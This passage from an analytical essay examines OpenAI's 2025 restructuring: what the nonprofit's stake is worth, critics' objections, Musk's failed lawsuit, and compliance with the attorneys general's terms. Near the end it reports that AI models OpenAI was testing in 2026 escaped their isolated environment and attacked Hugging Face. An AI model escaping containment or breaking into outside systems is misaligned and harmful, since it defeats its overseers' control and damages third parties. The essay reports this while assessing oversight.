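Mowshowitz did not set out a full calculation, leaving that to others. His estimate rests partly on reports that OpenAI was considering a stock market listing at $1 trillion. He thought Levine's $272 billion estimate for reaching the old caps was too low, but still believed that most of the money OpenAI might earn lay in futures where its profits passed $1 trillion. He concluded that the nonprofit had owned most of the company's future profits. He also quoted a projection that valued OpenAI at $30.9 trillion, but called it "deeply silly" as a basis for pricing.

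Mowshowitz also published a correction. He had first believed that the $500 billion valuation excluded the nonprofit's share, which would have made the whole company worth much more. In fact the valuation included it. He apologized for the error but left his estimate of the loss unchanged.

The correction matters because his figures fit a $1 trillion company much better than a $500 billion one. At $500 billion, OpenAI's actual valuation in October 2025, a loss of $250 billion means that the old claim was worth $380 billion, or 76 percent of the company. A loss of $500 billion is impossible, since the old claim would have to be worth $630 billion. At $1 trillion, a loss of $250 billion requires the old claim to have been worth just over half the company. At the actual valuation, if the old claim was worth a bare majority of the company, the loss was about $120 billion, before counting the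 warrant.

He also suspected that Microsoft had gained at the nonprofit's expense. OpenAI said that Microsoft's stake would have been 32.5 percent without the recent funding rounds. If that figure left out the nonprofit's claim, giving the nonprofit 26 percent should have cut Microsoft's stake to about 24 percent, but Microsoft got 27. However, OpenAI called the 32.5 percent figure "as-converted", so it may already have included the nonprofit's new shares. In that case, the new funding explains the whole drop to 27 percent.

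His most persuasive point is that even if OpenAI needed to offer uncapped shares to raise more money, it could have offered them only to new investors and kept the caps on existing stakes. Lifting those caps gave existing investors a benefit they had not paid for when they invested. Microsoft did give up some things in return, including its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power and any objection it might have raised to the conversion. A commenter on his post also argued that investors since Altman's dismissal had bought in on the understanding that OpenAI would become a normal company, and that if it had refused, the nonprofit's old claim might have been worth less than 26 percent of the converted business.

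OpenAI argues that the nonprofit kept control and got money it could use. Taylor wrote that it "now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". In a discussion that OpenAI (2025) summarized, OpenAI executives Jason Kwon and Joshua Achiam also emphasized that the nonprofit could start using its resources immediately. This argument has some merit. Under Levine's tiers, the old claim paid very little until the caps were reached, and a charity that wants to prepare the world for AGI may not want to wait until AGI has made OpenAI immensely rich. But although this explains why the nonprofit might want ordinary stock instead of its old claim, it doesn't justify the size of the stake, because the same argument would apply to a stake of 40 or 50 percent.

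The attorneys general's agreement also doesn't establish whether the nonprofit received a fair price. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the memorandum with California, OpenAI's board represented that the recapitalization was fair, and the attorney general relied on OpenAI's representations. Not For Private Gain said that nobody could fully assess the nonprofit's stake without the details of the old profit caps and the warrant, which OpenAI had not released. Mowshowitz was disappointed that both states accepted the financial terms but reasonably happy with the terms on control. He wrote that the control terms, if they hold, matter more than the nonprofit's share of the profits.

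### What the foundation owns and spends

The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with about $167 billion. *The New York Times* obtained the tax filing with these figures, and Slashdot excerpted its report in *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The nonprofit is now the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

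The total consists of $140.2 billion in stock and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, which IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) describes as warrants. If those rights are the warrant from the recapitalization, and the stock is still 26 percent of the company, the filing's figures imply that the warrant is worth roughly another 5 percent. That would bring the total to 31 percent, which is closer to a majority but still short of one. The warrant's value is also only an estimate, and it may never pay out.

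OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion by June 2026, when CBS News reported in *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. At that valuation, the nonprofit's 26 percent stake would be worth about $222 billion if undiluted. It is probably worth less, because each new funding round reduces the percentage held by existing owners who do not buy more shares.

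The foundation's spending is still small by comparison. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that the foundation would initially commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience" (technical work to reduce AI's risks and protect society from them). It gave no timetable. The foundation awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, although it held its new stock for only the last two months of that year. IT之家 reported that by early December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. The approved grants amount to 4 percent of the $25 billion.

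To spend much more, the foundation will probably have to sell stock, which could weaken its control. Its power to appoint directors comes from a special class of shares, but its ordinary stock helps protect those directors from being removed by other shareholders. Removing a director takes two-thirds of the vote. If every ordinary share carries one vote and the foundation owns 26 percent, about 90 percent of the remaining votes would have to favor removal. If the foundation sold down to 10 percent, 74 percent of them would be enough.

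## How Piper differs from other outside critics

Piper treated the conversion as a question of price, while other outside critics had broader objections. Some doubted that any price could be enough, some thought OpenAI's leaders were stealing, and some did not trust the nonprofit's board with the proceeds.

### Whether the nonprofit could sell control

Piper listed control of the business as the nonprofit's most crucial asset, but in her account a nonprofit "can sell anything it owns", including that control.

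Chan Loui accepted that a sale might be defensible but doubted that money could replace what the nonprofit would lose. She told 80,000 Hours that the nonprofit mattered because it held "a position that is rare" in the middle of a company building AGI, where it could make sure the work was safe. After a sale, it would be more like an ordinary corporate foundation, making grants from outside.

Wiblin therefore argued that the nonprofit should ask what control is worth to its own mission, as well as what buyers would pay, and keep control if the offer is below its worth to the mission. By that standard, the board might have to refuse $40 billion even if no buyer would pay more. Piper's comparison with a piece of land leaves out this difficulty, because most charities can do their work without any particular plot.

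Astral Codex Ten similarly argued that the nonprofit's mission is to create AI that benefits humanity, and that spending $40 billion on worthy AI causes seems much less like creating AI than running OpenAI does. Judges and attorneys general would therefore have to consider whether the board could sell at all, whatever the price.

The nonprofit's Delaware certificate of incorporation partly counters Piper's criticism. It commits the nonprofit to funding AI research, and a rich foundation that makes grants fits that wording fairly well.

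Chan Loui gave another answer herself. If investors stopped investing while the nonprofit had control, the nonprofit might end up in charge of a company that could not afford to build AGI, or that Google or Anthropic would beat to it. Wiblin wondered whether this was true, since OpenAI might find other investors who would accept the old terms. Later events weakened the argument, because in 2025 the nonprofit kept its power to appoint the for-profit's directors and OpenAI's valuation still kept rising. Investors evidently accepted some nonprofit control once the profit caps were gone, though they may have worried less because the nonprofit's board was nearly identical to the company's.

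The Not For Private Gain coalition wanted to keep the charity's legal safeguards. Its best argument is that the charity would be paid for selling control, but the public would lose most of the supervision by the attorneys general, which no payment to the charity would restore.

Public Citizen, a consumer watchdog, considers the nonprofit's control illusory. Its copresident, Robert Weissman, said the board "has behaved as a subordinate to the for-profit" and had shown no commitment to the mission. He concluded that the board should be replaced. Piper also thought the board had little real power, but she concluded that selling control might be sensible.

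### Theft and good faith

Sigal Samuel, Piper's colleague at Future Perfect, wrote in Vox in September 2024 that the change felt like theft. The best support for her view is how much OpenAI gained by being a charity. Wiblin pointed out that talented scientists had joined because of the nonprofit structure, that Musk and others had donated to it, and that its stated purpose had earned it goodwill and perhaps lighter government scrutiny. He thought many of these people would be cheated if the nonprofit did not receive full compensation.

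Piper would agree, but Samuel's complaint can go further than hers. Paying the nonprofit a fair price does nothing for a researcher who turned down another job to work for a charity. Piper's test covers only what the nonprofit receives, not promises made to anyone else.

Mowshowitz used "theft" in the title of his post on the October 2025 deal, yet he approved of much of what the attorneys general had secured on control. These views are consistent because "theft" referred to how much wealth had passed from the nonprofit to investors, which could be enormous even if the negotiators did well on safety.

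Mowshowitz and Piper disagree less than their language suggests. Piper rejected Musk's bait-and-switch charge partly because she thought OpenAI's leaders had been sincere, but also because she thought it was "far too soon" to make it, since nobody had settled a price. Mowshowitz wrote a year later, when he could see the terms.

Chan Loui, like Piper, put more weight on circumstances than on motives. She understood why OpenAI had sought investors in 2019, and thought the problem was the size of the sums, which "completely engulf the nonprofit". She was also wary of treating the staff's support for Altman in 2023 as a verdict on the board, because they all had a financial interest in the for-profit.

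### What the critics wanted done

Piper asked people to wait, demand transparency and hold the board to its duty to get a proper valuation. She wanted legal action only if the nonprofit sold too cheaply.

Chan Loui, who had practiced nonprofit law for decades, preferred a deal that the attorneys general could support. She wanted the nonprofit to take some cash and some voting shares, so it could start work immediately and still have a say in the company. She compared taking only shares it could not sell to receiving a bequest and "waiting for the other person to die". If the attorneys general did not want to sue over a bad deal, she said, they could let a group with a special interest in the charity do so. She cited a Hawaii case in which the courts let neighbors sue to keep a food concession off a trust's property, even though the attorney general was on the other side.

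Public Citizen's proposal was the most drastic. Weissman wanted the authorities to dissolve the nonprofit, auction its assets and give the proceeds to a new charity with no links to the existing board. Piper distrusted that board, but she did not discuss who should run the foundation she thought might do more good than the old structure. The foundation would presumably have the same directors, a problem Weissman's proposal would avoid.

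The problem with an auction is that it would sell control to the highest bidder, perhaps Musk or Google, and leave the new charity making grants from outside OpenAI, a position Chan Loui thought far inferior.

The settlement that the attorneys general negotiated was closest to what Chan Loui and Not For Private Gain had called for, because it preserved much of the nonprofit's control. Piper's demand for transparency was less successful, because outsiders still lack the figures they would need for the valuation she asked for.

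No evidence has turned up that Piper's article influenced the attorneys general or the other critics. Piper reported that California's attorney general had already told The Information that his office was committed to protecting charitable assets. Chan Loui gave the same price range a month after Piper, but described it as what she was hearing. The only influence that can be traced is on Piper, who quoted Chan Loui and relied on Mowshowitz's valuation.

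### Musk's lawsuit

Musk was a competitor as well as a critic. He gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and started his own AI company in 2023. In a lawsuit the next year, he accused Altman and Brockman of using his donations to build a business that had abandoned its mission. His lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that "you can't steal a charity" and, according to the Daily Journal, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos.

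Musk's commercial interest does not make the accusation false, but his conduct fits poorly with it, because he offered to buy the nonprofit's assets while suing to stop the conversion. He also sought remedies that went far beyond Piper's. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, they included damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

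In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the conversion while the case continued. Fortune (2025) reported her finding that Musk "has not demonstrated likelihood of success on the merits", but she offered him an early trial. Astral Codex Ten explained that the main obstacle was Musk's right to sue, which depended on whether he had attached conditions to his donations. The judge thought his case looked strong if he had. Wiblin put Musk's chance of winning at 45 percent.

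Musk had also asked California's attorney general for relator status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf. The attorney general refused, according to OpenAI's April 2025 court filing, *Statement of Recent Decision*. In January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers sent to trial the claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. She considered the evidence unclear, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

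The trial ended on 18 May 2026. After three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the judge accepted it the same day. The judge dismissed Musk's claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

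The Decoder (2026) found from the verdict form that the jurors answered only questions about timing. Their finding concerned events already years old when Musk sued in 2024. Ray Seilie, a trial attorney interviewed in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*, said the case had left open how freely nonprofits may restructure after making commitments to donors and the public. The case also left open whether the nonprofit received a fair price in October 2025.

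Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, because the outcome created "a precedent to loot charities". That overstates the verdict's effect, since a jury's finding that one donor sued too late sets no rule about what charities may sell. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, according to Fortune (2026). Web searches found no report that Musk had filed one.

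### OpenAI's reply

A group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop OpenAI's restructuring, value the nonprofit's assets and give them to charities independent of OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers replied to Bonta on 15 May 2025 in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature*. They wrote that the plan was "not a sale or a conversion, or anything of the kind", because the nonprofit would keep control. For the same reason, they dismissed comparisons with health charities that had become businesses and called Musk's bid irrelevant.

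This was a fair description of the plan by then, but OpenAI had promised only ten days earlier to keep the nonprofit in control. When the petitioners wrote on 9 April, the announced plan would still have removed that control.

The reply also does not rebut Piper's main argument. The lawyers wrote that the nonprofit would "exchange its current economic interests" in the capped business for a substantial stake in the new one. A charity must get fair value for an asset it exchanges, even if it keeps control, and the lawyers gave no figure for the value of either the current interests or the new stake.

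They did offer evidence against one item on Piper's list. According to the letter, the nonprofit had transferred certain assets to the for-profit in 2019 for a capped stake, at a price based on an independent valuation, and its charitable assets had since consisted mainly of its claims on the business. If that is right, the nonprofit had much less intellectual property left to sell than Piper believed, and the fairness of the 2025 deal depends even more on the value of the returns above the cap.

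The lawyers cited Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, as another charity that pursues its mission through a for-profit subsidiary. The example shows that the arrangement is not improper in itself. But Chan Loui had noted that in most such arrangements she had seen, the charity owned all or nearly all of the subsidiary, whereas outside investors had put billions into OpenAI's subsidiary.

The letter also linked OpenAI's critics to Musk. The lawyers accused OpenAI's "most powerful detractors", many of whom stood to profit if it failed, of sponsoring a false narrative, and wrote that the petitioners' legal positions echoed those of its competitors. Competitors had joined the dispute, as Musk had sued OpenAI and Meta had written to Bonta in December 2024 to ask him to intervene. But the lawyers gave no evidence that the petitioners were acting for either of them, and people with different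 motives can make the same legal argument.

The accusation fits Piper especially poorly. Seven months earlier, she had rejected Musk's central charge and told readers that he had "his own reasons to be competitive with OpenAI". Her employer also had a commercial partnership with OpenAI.

### Compliance since the deal

The attorneys general chose to rely on the nonprofit's continuing control, so the value of the settlement depends on whether the nonprofit uses that control. Not For Private Gain (2026) assessed 20 of OpenAI's commitments in September, using public information.

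| Assessment | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The nonprofit can still appoint and remove the for-profit's directors |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Leaders meet regularly with the attorneys general |
| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Directors consider only the mission in safety decisions; the nonprofit gets the staff and resources it needs; most of the for-profit's directors are independent |
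| Uncertain | 1 | Independent directors run the audit, pay and nominating committees |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director serves only the nonprofit; the for-profit publishes an annual report on its mission |

"Presumed" usually means that the coalition found no public sign of a breach, so the eight commitments in that row are weak evidence of good behavior. Paul Christiano's appointment that month met the commitment to add a second director who serves only the nonprofit.

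The best evidence that the nonprofit has real power came from Musk's trial. Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety and security committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model and met no resistance. It had caused other delays by requesting more information. Kolter gave few public details about when or why, but his testimony counts against Public Citizen's view that the control is illusory. It also suggests that Piper may have generalized too much from the board's failure to remove Altman.

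An incident in the summer of 2026 suggested the opposite. AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were behind the attack.

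Not For Private Gain could not tell whether anyone had informed the safety committee of the earlier warning signs. The committee's members are part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. Before the coalition published its assessment, OpenAI had said the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack, promised new safeguards and a revised version of its rules for releasing models, and taken steps to slow training.

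Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial that the for-profit is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objected that this description ignored the nonprofit's duty of oversight. The nonprofit Taylor described is close to the kind of foundation that Piper thought might do more good than control on paper. But in March 2026 the nonprofit planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, which was less than 1 percent of its stake, while a private foundation would have to pay out 5 percent.
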